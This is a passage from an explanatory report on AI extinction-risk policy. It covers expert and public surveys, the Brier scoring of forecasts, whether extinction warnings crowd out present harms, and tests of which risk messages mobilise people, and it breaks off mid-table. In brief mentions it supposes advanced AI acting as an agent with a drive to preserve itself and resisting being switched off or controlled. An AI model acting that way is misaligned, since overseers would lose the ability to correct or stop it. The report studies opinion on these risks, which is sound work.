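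The experts' answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people will be able to control and tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other expected advanced AI to behave more like an agent, with a drive to preserve itself. But the clusters overlapped. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. An expert who tells a minister that catastrophic risks are overstated may therefore still want her to take them seriously.

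Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers, which would produce the same pattern. Field also gave his respondents short passages on AI risk, and these barely changed their views. About 10% of the people he contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship programme that funded him.

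The clusters suggest that an official would learn more by asking why a speaker expects AI to resist or accept control than by asking for their p(doom). The answer reveals the assumption behind the number, and she can put that assumption to someone who disagrees.

### Scoring a forecast

Officials normally judge a forecaster by past results. If a weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days, and it rains on about seventy of them, she is well calibrated. The Brier score measures the accuracy of each forecast as (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. She scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 on each rainy day and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 on each dry day, for an average of about 0.21. A rival who said 50% every day would average 0.25.

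This scoring works badly for extinction. If the deadline passes without a catastrophe, someone who said 10% scores 0.01 and someone who said 90% scores 0.81. Extinction would reverse those scores, but nobody would be alive to calculate them, so the recorded scores can only be worse for people who gave higher probabilities. A decade without a catastrophe also wouldn't prove that 10% was right, since events with a 10% chance fail to happen nine times in ten. Conditional forecasts are even harder to check. If governments regulate AI next year, Williams's 70% can never be scored.

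Short-range forecasts build a track record. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people's predictions for the year with what happened, and a new survey for 2026 was already open. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The panel's forecasts can be checked against the FBI's figures for that year.

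Even these forecasts need exact definitions. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Most people would call that a restriction, but it did not count because the models were already on sale.

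Narayanan and Kapoor explain why being right about cybercrime doesn't show that someone is right about extinction. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster always says 1%, a hundred times too high. On average, the exaggeration adds (0.01 − 0.0001)², or about 0.0001, to her Brier score, a measure of forecasting error. Saying 60% for an everyday event whose true chance is 70% adds 0.01, a hundred times as much. A forecaster can therefore have an excellent record while greatly overstating the chance of rare disasters. In a similar example, Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that detecting the exaggeration reliably with the Brier score would take about a trillion forecasts.

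### Are the figures too unreliable to guide policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on stated probabilities of AI catastrophe, because these are personal judgements, or "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a probability needs a basis that a sceptic can examine. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of thousands of similar drivers, but there is no record of similar extinctions. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have counted the small ones and understand the physics, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and governments will develop.

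They also suspect that the judgements are too high, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Their most practical point is that restrictions need legitimacy. A government that limits what companies may release has to justify this to those who lose money, and an expert's estimate of 10% is a poor justification.

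One argument for stating a number is that it lets others hold the speaker to account. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by an employee of the forecasting website Metaculus, argues that probabilities usefully complement scenarios and other qualitative advice. Metaculus has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and accountability is weakest when nobody can score the forecast.

Governments already act on uncertain estimates of rare disasters. Britain's risk planners, as described earlier, looked for evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the coming year. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100, spread evenly over the period, is about 1 in 20,000 a year. Even this estimate, the lower of the tournament's two medians, is above the planners' threshold, so an official deciding whether to plan for the risk doesn't need to know whether the experts or the superforecasters are right. The case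 for planning is stronger at higher estimates. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the 272-expert study discussed earlier, most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and require action, although "catastrophe" there includes a loss of $100 billion.

Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the British test requires evidence, and that a superforecaster's hunch is not evidence. They could add that the risk may lie mostly in later decades. But if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say with confidence that it is small, so their argument does not by itself justify advising governments to reject restrictions on AI development. They defend that advice by putting the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit other people's freedom. That is a reasonable political principle, but someone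 who thinks AI could end humanity will want to put the burden elsewhere.

In practice the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Narayanan and Kapoor favour policies that would do good whether the risk is large or negligible, and a very rough estimate is enough to justify planning, research and testing. A halt to AI development would cost far more, and the existing estimates are too weak to justify one by themselves.

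### Trust, and how likely extinction must be

Advisers sometimes leave out their doubts because they fear losing trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Admitting uncertainty about facts on subjects such as immigration and global warming reduced trust only slightly, and mostly when the researchers used a vague phrase rather than a numerical range.

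The participants in that experiment were members of the public judging present facts. In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) tested national security professionals, who are much more like the officials an adviser would brief. Professionals given numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky action and more willing to gather further information. But when they made the estimates themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident. Neither experiment used a figure as disputed as p(doom), so an adviser can conclude only that giving a number with an honest range is unlikely to ruin her reputation.

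A stated probability of catastrophe may not lead to action. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. The median American put the chance of human extinction from any cause this century at 5%. People wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but thought the chance would have to be around 30% before prevention became the very highest priority. Giving them reasons to rank it higher made little difference.

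Most of the figures in the table fall below 30%, including Hubinger's if it is read as roughly 10%. This gives campaigners a motive to quote the highest number they can find or to leave out the condition attached to it. They may not need to, because participants already supported far more spending at 5%, and few of the measures governments are considering require AI to outrank every other priority. Officials, unlike the participants, have to divide a budget and might choose a different threshold.

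### Do officials use these figures?

The clearest example of an official quoting a p(doom) comes from Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who called herself a techno-optimist because hers was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor, who report the remark, would not call someone with even a hundredth of that figure an optimist. Khan may have been comparing herself with the people she had been hearing from, some of whom give much higher figures. Either way, the number failed at its most basic purpose, which is to show how worried she was.

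Elsewhere, officials have mostly described the risk in words rather than numbers. Sunak, Burnham and British civil servants all hedged the warnings quoted earlier without giving a percentage. They may have seen figures in private. Nobody appears to have published a poll asking security officials what probability of extinction would justify which measures, and such a poll would be more useful than another survey of AI researchers.

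Despite this reluctance, British intelligence analysts and risk planners routinely use probabilities that an official can trace to a method and defend to colleagues. A finance ministry could use the 2026 panel's forecast in the same way. The panel forecast that reported cybercrime losses will reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The ministry could compare the difference with the cost of better defences, and check within a year whether reported losses were in line with the forecast.

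## Does the public accept the extinction claim, and does it displace concern about present harms?

A finance ministry can plan for cybercrime losses without asking what voters think, but politicians have to be more careful with extinction because they must talk about it in public. Polls that measure agreement with the claim can help a minister judge whether voters will think her foolish for raising it, and polls that measure its salience can help her judge whether they will mind if she ignores it. Most Americans agreed with the 2023 statement when a pollster showed it to them, yet few people name AI when asked what might end humanity. A minister therefore takes little political risk whether she repeats the warning or ignores it.

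Some critics think attention to extinction risk does harm by drawing concern away from damage that AI already causes. Experiments with about 10,800 people showed little sign of this effect on individual opinion. There is much less evidence about how governments divide their time and money.

### Agreement with the 2023 statement

In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a think tank that works with foundations and non-profits, asked Americans whether they agreed with the statement. It found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed. It then put the same question to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers, which it describes in Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety). In the new sample 31.2% disagreed, and Rethink Priorities sorted their reasons into themes:

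| Reason for disagreeing | Share of objectors |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will keep AI under control | 8.8% |
| AI brings benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of such harm | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

These are shares of the objectors, so the 36% who put other priorities first were only about 11% of the whole sample. About 7% of the whole sample objected that AI would not cause extinction. The group of objectors was also small. Rethink Priorities equates 0.6% of it with two respondents, which implies roughly 330 people.

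Many objectors disliked the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." Others thought climate change was more urgent, and younger objectors were more likely than older ones to put other priorities first (43.3% versus 27.8%). The comparison helped the statement's organisers convey how serious they thought the danger was, but it also invited people to rank AI against threats they already feared. Someone who rejects the ranking may still want governments to act. One objector considered the extinction risk "overblown" and was more worried about governments using AI against their own people.

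Those who said "not yet" often treated the weakness of current AI as sufficient reason for their view. One of them mentioned being unable to get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. They seldom explained why preparation could wait until the danger arrived. Rethink Priorities suggests that campaigners should argue for preparing early, which they can do without claiming that the danger is close. The objection dates from 2023, and people who have used newer systems may find it less convincing.

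People can also agree with the statement while considering the risk remote, just as they might want the world to reduce the risk of an asteroid strike. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate 18 risks for likelihood and impact. Both groups thought existential risks less likely than economic or ethical ones, but more damaging if they happened. The voters rated AI risks in general as likelier and more damaging than the experts did. The expert figures deserve caution because the researchers emailed 8,000 people to find those 120.

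People's numerical estimates are no more reliable. In an earlier Rethink Priorities survey, the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at around 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. The median is three times the 5% that Coleman, Caviola and colleagues got from Americans for extinction from any cause, including AI. Most respondents had probably never thought about the number before, and small differences between the surveys could easily have changed their answers.

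### What people name without a prompt

In *British public perception of existential risks*, also from Rethink Priorities, Elsey and Moss (2024) asked 1,452 British adults to write down the three things they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, without giving them a list to choose from. After weighting the answers to match the population, they estimate that 9% of British adults would name AI, far fewer than would name climate change (58%), nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction (42%), pandemics (37%) or cosmic events such as asteroids (25%).

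The polling company YouGov asked Britons a similar question in 2023, but let them pick up to three threats from a list. About 17% picked robots or AI, nearly twice the share who named it unprompted a year later. The change in format does not easily explain this drop. Most people in the 2024 survey gave three answers, whereas YouGov's respondents seem to have picked about two each, so the later percentages should generally be higher. The share naming climate change did rise, from 38% to 58%.

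Elsey and Moss offer two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI as a cause of extinction until someone suggests it, or they may think of it and keep quiet for fear of looking silly, which is the kind of silence that the organisers of the 2023 statement hoped to break. A minister who raises the subject will find that many voters already agree with her if they are merely embarrassed, but she will have to make the whole case herself if the idea has not occurred to them.

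Even the 9% probably overstates AI's political importance, because the question was already about extinction, while voters deciding whom to support have many other things in mind. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns on AI, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Trippenbach and colleagues report that respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a press release for the survey, gives the group's purpose as "making responsible AI a human priority". That gives it some interest in showing that AI is not a priority yet, but the ranking fits what independent pollsters have found.

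Voters may still care about AI because of its effect on other problems. Seismic worked with a Swedish organisation on a 2026 survey (Futurion, 2026), in which Swedes saw war and terrorism, and crime and violence, as society's biggest problems and expected AI to make both worse. They were even more pessimistic about its effects on disinformation and unemployment. A politician in Sweden could therefore lose votes over AI even if no voter ranked it as the biggest problem.

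Concern can also be widespread without being strong. Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025 and found that worry about AI had grown since 2023, but 37% worried "only a little bit" and 19% not at all. That 56% worried little or not at all is compatible with 59% having agreed with the statement, since people can endorse a global priority but rarely think about it.

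Public support for AI policies may not depend much on fear of catastrophe. Engagious (2026) found in a message test that respondents supported six proposed policies, including mandatory reporting of AI incidents, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

### Newer polls, and how wording changes the answer

Opinion of AI has worsened in 2026. In the latest survey by Gallup and Bentley University, only 9% of Americans said AI does more good than harm. Among adults under 30, 47% said it does more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) reports a smaller change in Britain, where the share of adults who see more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs. These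 questions concern jobs or harm in general, so they can't show whether more people now fear extinction.

GZERO Media (2026) reports that in a global poll by the research company Public First, loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common concerns, along with job losses and misuse. Many respondents described AI taking control as a major source of anxiety. Voters may therefore accept the idea of losing control more easily than the idea of extinction, though loss of control is also a vaguer idea.

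Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* reports that 85% of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 were concerned about "loss of human oversight in AI use". That total includes the 27.4% who were "somewhat" concerned. Without them it drops to 58%, and only 31% were "extremely" concerned. The phrase is also vague, so respondents may have had very different things in mind. Some perhaps imagined a system that nobody can switch off, and others an insurer that lets software reject claims, like the one in Kamala Harris's London speech.

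| What the pollster asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do you agree with the 2023 statement? (Rethink Priorities) | Americans, 2023 | 59% agreed |
| Which threats on this list are most likely to cause extinction? (YouGov, cited by Elsey and Moss) | Britons, 2023 | About 17% picked AI or robots |
| Which three things are most likely to cause extinction? No list given (Elsey and Moss) | Britons, 2024 | 9% named AI |
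| How much do you worry about AI? (Rethink Priorities) | Americans, 2025 | 56% only a little or not at all |
| How concerned are you about losing human oversight of AI? (Verasight) | Americans, 2025 | 31% extremely; 58% at least very; 85% at least somewhat |

The same problem affects claims about trends. Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about loss of control has been "holding steady" at around 60%, citing a poll that the British government's science and technology department published in 2023 and Seismic's five-country survey of 2025. Different organisations ran these polls in different sets of countries, so similar totals do not show that opinion stayed the same. A large fall between two such polls would not show that people had stopped worrying, either. If Verasight stopped counting the "somewhat" concerned, its total would drop by 27 points without anyone changing their mind.

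Seismic's Swedish survey cannot extend the series, because Sweden was not among the five countries surveyed in 2025. To establish a trend, a pollster would have to ask the same population the same question, with the same answer options, at least twice. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, an overview of the research, similarly warns that results depend heavily on how pollsters frame questions, whom they sample and when they ask. An official who receives a striking percentage should ask to see the questionnaire.

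### Do extinction warnings reduce concern about present harms?

Shortly after the 2023 statement appeared, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Dan Hendrycks had already answered this kind of objection on Twitter when he announced the statement. He wrote that societies can manage several risks at once, so the choice is "yes/and" rather than "either/or", and that it would be reckless to ignore present harms. His reply was about what societies can do, whereas the critics were making a claim about how people actually react to extinction warnings, which researchers can test.

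*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. No one took part in more than one experiment, and the samples were balanced by gender and political ideology.

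Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. The second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, the third read about AI's benefits, and the fourth, a control group, read no headlines. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

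The extinction headlines raised people's average rating of AI's capability to cause existential harm. Compared with the control group, the rating was 0.28 points higher on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 higher in the third. Ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms also rose, whereas they should have fallen if the critics were right. The increase was 0.18 in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though after statistical correction the increase in the third could easily have been chance. Reading about extinction may have made people slightly more wary of AI in general.

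One result supports the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This might be a simple contrast effect, in which a biased hiring program seems less serious after five stories about human extinction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three or four would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if none of the effects existed. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold (adjusted p = 0.051).

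The third experiment did not reproduce the effect found in the second. The extinction headlines raised the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.11, a change indistinguishable from zero. The third experiment deserves more weight because it was larger and every participant rated all the outcomes, whereas people in the second rated only one outcome of each kind. But it included no Britons, so it can't rule out that British readers react differently. Even if the distraction in the second experiment was real, it was modest, at less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

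Participants were already more worried about immediate harms than existential ones. In the third experiment they judged AI more capable of causing immediate harms and more likely to do so, including those who had just read about extinction. Hoes says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Gilardi adds that public debate should not be "either-or", which is close to what Hendrycks said.

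"Automatically" is a sensible qualification, because the participants answered immediately after reading five headlines, which is very different from seeing three years of news coverage. Rating scales also let people rate every risk as serious, so someone could become more worried about extinction without becoming less concerned about fraud. But a person with one evening a month for campaigning, or one donation to make, has to choose between them.

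Polls over a longer period do not suggest that people have stopped worrying about present harms. YouGov found that 35% of American workers were concerned about losing their jobs or working hours to AI in July 2023, and the figure was the same in 2025, with little change in between. Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study for the website Clearer Thinking, compared 16 concerns and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried Americans most. YouGov's series begins after the 2023 statement, and there was no control group that had not heard extinction warnings, so worry about jobs might have grown without the warnings. Still, the steady figures make it hard to argue that the warnings displaced such worries.

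### Agendas, budgets and regulators' time

Many critics worry more about the effect on governments than on readers. Ministers have limited time, and regulators have enough staff to investigate only some companies. Extinction warnings could therefore push discrimination or fraud off the official agenda even if every voter cared about those harms as much as before, and experiments on individuals can't test for this effect.

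Kayser-Bril supports the argument by comparing official documents. He writes that American government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 did not list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, whereas von der Leyen was talking about extinction by September 2023. This shows that extinction was added to the agenda, but he would also need to show that something else was dropped. His best candidate is the AI Act, but if von der Leyen did try to weaken it, her offer of supercomputers to start-ups suggests another motive, worry about foreign competition.

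Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set the argument out as a chain of claims and examined each one. Talk of existential risk, on this account, has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives come to dominate policy discussions while calling for self-regulation.
- Companies steer public debate towards the future.
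- Politicians concentrate their legislation on future systems.

According to the argument, governments will neglect the harms AI is causing now if all this happens. Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has an interest in rejecting that conclusion.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence that talk of existential risk causes any of the four. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and may also be why more people began to worry about extinction. Executives have long been prominent in policy debates in other industries, where they usually play risks down. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the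 largest AI models. President Biden's executive order also dealt with bias, fraud and the loss of jobs.

These examples refute the strong claim that politicians who hear about extinction forget everything else. They don't rule out the weaker claim that politicians would have done more about present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction. California's legislators spent time on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows how they would otherwise have spent that time. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are possible. For example, a government worried about bias might require companies to clean up their training data, which might do little to prevent an existential disaster.

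Britain is a better test of displacement than California because its government committed money. The £100 million taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute shifted its focus from promoting British AI towards safety during 2023. If extinction warnings helped cause that shift, they seem to have displaced the promotion of AI more than any work on discrimination or fraud. The institute's remit also included bias and misinformation. However, a government alarmed only by present harms might have given the £100 million to existing regulators, and nothing in the British record rules that out.

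The Bletchley summit is the clearest case of an agenda that favoured the most severe risks. Swoboda and colleagues consider this natural for an international meeting, and compare it with climate summits that focus on global warming rather than air pollution. That is reasonable as long as other meetings deal with the remaining risks, but poorer countries may be less confident that they will. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that rich countries' concern with existential risk can hide suffering elsewhere, and points to misinformation campaigns in Kenya that predate systems like ChatGPT. If that is right, European voters could remain as worried as ever about harms in Europe while harms in Kenya received no attention.

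At least one legislature seems to have tried to prevent extinction fears from distracting policymakers. The same essay reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not divert policymakers from more immediate issues, such as cyber-attacks and the sexual exploitation of children. The Lords also accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out.

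A proper test would measure how officials used their resources. Researchers could count the staff whom regulators assigned to algorithmic discrimination before and after May 2023, or compare government grants for work on present harms with those for extreme risks. Neither Kayser-Bril nor Swoboda and colleagues make such a comparison, so the case for displacement in government remains plausible but weak.

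The argument that extinction warnings displace concern about present harms is strongest for a single meeting, where time is fixed. An adviser who spends twelve of her fifteen minutes with a minister on extinction has three left for fraud. Over a year, the minister can hire more people, as the British government did when it set up its AI Safety Institute, so more attention to one subject need not mean less for the other.

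## Which messages about AI risk move people to act in tests?

Two tests, one American and one British, compared how well messages about extinction and a range of other AI harms mobilised people, and extinction came last in both. Other studies found that people who read or listen to the case for extinction risk tend to come away thinking extinction is more likely. These results are compatible, since people can believe a danger is real without feeling any urge to act on it. All of these studies recruited members of the public, so they are only indirect evidence of how officials would respond.

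### The Seismic Foundation's test of 18 messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which messages would make them most likely to act. The researchers wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and the respondent picked the most and least compelling.

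Market researchers call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It makes people put something last, so they can't give everything high marks, as many do on ordinary rating scales when the subject is AI risk.

The 1,063 respondents saw 15 screens of four messages each, which makes 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 for each of the 18 messages. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) ÷ times shown

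Suppose people chose a message about jobs as the most compelling 1,240 times and as the least compelling 710 times. Its score would be (1,240 − 710) ÷ 3,540, or about +0.15. If everyone had chosen at random, they would have picked each message as most compelling about 885 times and as least compelling about as often, for a score of zero. Researchers often fit a statistical model instead of counting, but a zero in the Seismic results also means that people picked the message as most and least compelling about equally often.

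Each screen produces exactly one "best" and one "worst", so under this formula the 18 scores must average roughly zero. The score for a message about jobs can't rise unless another message's score falls. The scores could also look the same whether respondents found all 18 messages gripping or all 18 dull. A low score therefore means that people usually preferred other messages on the screen, but it doesn't measure how many would have acted on the message if they had seen it alone.

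| Theme | Overall result | Where it did relatively well |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Highest | People aged 65 and over |
| Children | Close behind, with little difference between wordings | Women, and people aged 65 and over |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Often chosen as least compelling | People aged 25 to 34 |
| Mental health | Often chosen as least compelling, mainly because of one message | People aged 35 to 44 |
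| Existential risk | Lowest | People aged 18 to 24, who put it fourth of six |

Most groups ranked existential risk last or second to last among the themes, but the youngest adults ranked two others below it. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore slightly overstate their results when they call it the worst theme "across all demographics".

The mental health result depended heavily on one of the theme's three messages, which read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the result for the whole theme, while the other two messages averaged zero. Extinction warnings were also tested with only three sentences, out of the many ways they could be written. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the theme matters more than the wording, because messages about jobs and children did well in every style tested, but they accept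 that they could try only a few of the messages a campaigner might write.

Respondents in the test chose sentences on a screen rather than signing a petition or writing to a representative, and the researchers' own focus groups suggest that these choices can be a misleading guide to action. Focus group participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the danger to their own jobs with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The most compelling theme in the survey may therefore lead people to retrain rather than act politically.

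### Why might extinction have come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. First, according to terror management theory, people reminded of their own death defend themselves by clinging to their existing views and dismissing the reminder. The second explanation is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. Someone with this bias may find it unrealistic that AI could go from writing emails to threatening humanity in a few years. The third is the self-reference effect. People engage more easily with information they can relate to their own lives, which is hard to do with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

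The study tested none of these explanations. It recorded which sentences people chose but not why, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the explanations from research on other subjects. Researchers could easily test them directly, for example by comparing a warning that AI might kill everyone with a warning that it might permanently take power from everyone but leave them alive. If fear of death is what puts people off, the second warning should do better.

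Their ranking doesn't fit well with the explanation that reminders of death put people off, because weapons of mass destruction also remind people that they could die, yet that theme did better than inequality, which doesn't. The self-reference effect is a more convincing explanation, because nearly everyone has had a job or knows a child. An obvious counterexample is *The Day After*, a 1983 film that influenced opinion on nuclear weapons although hardly any of its viewers had experienced a nuclear attack. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many people could still remember the bombed cities of the Second World War. That is a fair answer, but it implies that photographs and recent history can make a danger feel personal. An AI disaster well short of extinction might one day make warnings about AI feel personal too.

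### Social Change Lab's trial

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a trial of 3,467 British adults in early 2026, it tested 11 arguments about AI, including environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction caused by superintelligence. The lab preregistered the trial, committing to a plan before seeing the results. It measured how willing people were to act and gave them the chance to sign a real petition for AI regulation, which more than a quarter signed.

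In Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026), the lab describes how strongly different AI harms mobilised people. On its index, environmental harms scored highest at 100 and extinction lowest at 14. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without a prompt, scored 58, and harm to relationships scored 38.

The top score is exactly 100, which suggests that the lab set the strongest argument, the environment, at 100 and scored the others relative to it. On that reading, extinction's 14 means that it had about a seventh of the environment's effect, whatever the size of that effect. The 14 is not the percentage of people who would act, because the environment's 100 would then mean that everyone who read about it was willing to act, which no message achieves.

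An invented example shows why the size of the effects matters. Suppose people rate their willingness to act from 1 to 7, those who have read nothing average 3, and the index counts that 3 as zero. If the environmental argument raises the average to 5 and the extinction argument raises it to 3.28, extinction scores 14, because its gain of 0.28 is 14% of the environmental argument's gain of 2. If the environmental argument raises the average only to 3.5 and extinction raises it to 3.07, extinction still scores 14. In the first case, a campaigner would be foolish to lead with extinction. In the second, she would lose less than half a point by doing so, and might choose to talk about extinction anyway because it is what worries her.

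The middle of the ranking is also less reliable than the ends. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, a funding appeal on the charitable funding site Manifund, describes the lab's plan to show different messages to different people. If the lab divided its 3,467 participants evenly among the 11 arguments, about 315 people read each one. With groups of that size, and about a quarter of people signing the petition, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points between two equally good arguments. Chance is a less likely explanation for the distance between 100 and 14 in the ranking than for the distance between 58 and 38.

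The lab found that anger was the emotion most closely associated with action, ahead of fear and anxiety. It randomized only what people read, so those who were more willing to act may also have been quicker to get angry. The link is still plausible, because angry people usually have somebody to blame. *UK Compass*, a 2026 report on British opinion of AI, quotes a former teacher in Lancashire who said, "It's for those people up there, it's not for us." *UK Compass* found that such views were already affecting how people vote. A company that wants to use a town's water is an easy target for that resentment. An extinction warning describes something nobody has done yet, so it probably leaves most readers frightened or resigned.

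Some of the lab's supporters have an interest in the result. Its funding appeal names the Climate Emergency Fund among its recent donors. By July 2026, that fund had given more than a third of the year's grants to groups working on data centres and AI, and the article in Waging Nonviolence urges other donors to join it. A finding that environmental harms mobilise people best is convenient for a climate funder. Preregistration gives some protection, because it limits researchers' freedom to choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. The lab also acknowledged in the appeal that a message which works in an experiment might not work in a real campaign.

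Recent protests are broadly consistent with the lab's ranking. Seattle residents sent the city council more than 96,000 emails before it adopted a moratorium on data centres. Britain's biggest AI protest so far, a march past the London offices of several AI companies in early 2026, drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. PauseAI, which wants to halt development of the most advanced systems, co-organised the march, but many marchers talked about data centres and water.

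The comparison is slightly unfair to extinction warnings. A city council can refuse a building permit next month, whereas a pause in AI development would need agreement from several governments and some very rich companies. People may have written to the council because they thought they could win. But this cannot fully explain the lab's result, because the petition in its trial was about regulating AI rather than a local building.

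### A threat can alarm people without moving them to act

Social Change Lab also looked at what makes people see AI as a threat, and the top result was different. Transformer reports that autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, were the issue most likely to do this. Reading about AI in warfare reportedly raised concern about extinction more than reading about extinction did. People may find it easier to believe in a catastrophe when they can picture the machines involved.

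Campaigners might therefore talk about weapons if they want the public to take AI seriously, but should probably talk about water and electricity to get signatures. The London march is a small example of this difference. It took place in a week when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated the headlines, and a speaker warned the crowd about autonomous weapons, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about the dispute had not been following it.

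In October 2025, weapons of mass destruction came in the middle of the Seismic ranking. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that worries about global security had raised even that score. Their theme covered weapons that AI might help people build or use, which differ from machines that choose whom to kill, so the two results do not contradict each other.

### Can the extinction case change minds?

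The studies that favour extinction messages mostly measured belief. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and challenged him with counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Soares and Kestin reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

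Eighty-nine people completed a survey both before and after the event. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 kept them the same. Agreement with the wording of the 2023 statement rose from 93% to 96%, a difference of about two people, while the share who agreed strongly rose from 73% to 85%.

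The effect depended on how much people already knew:

| Familiarity with the argument beforehand | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
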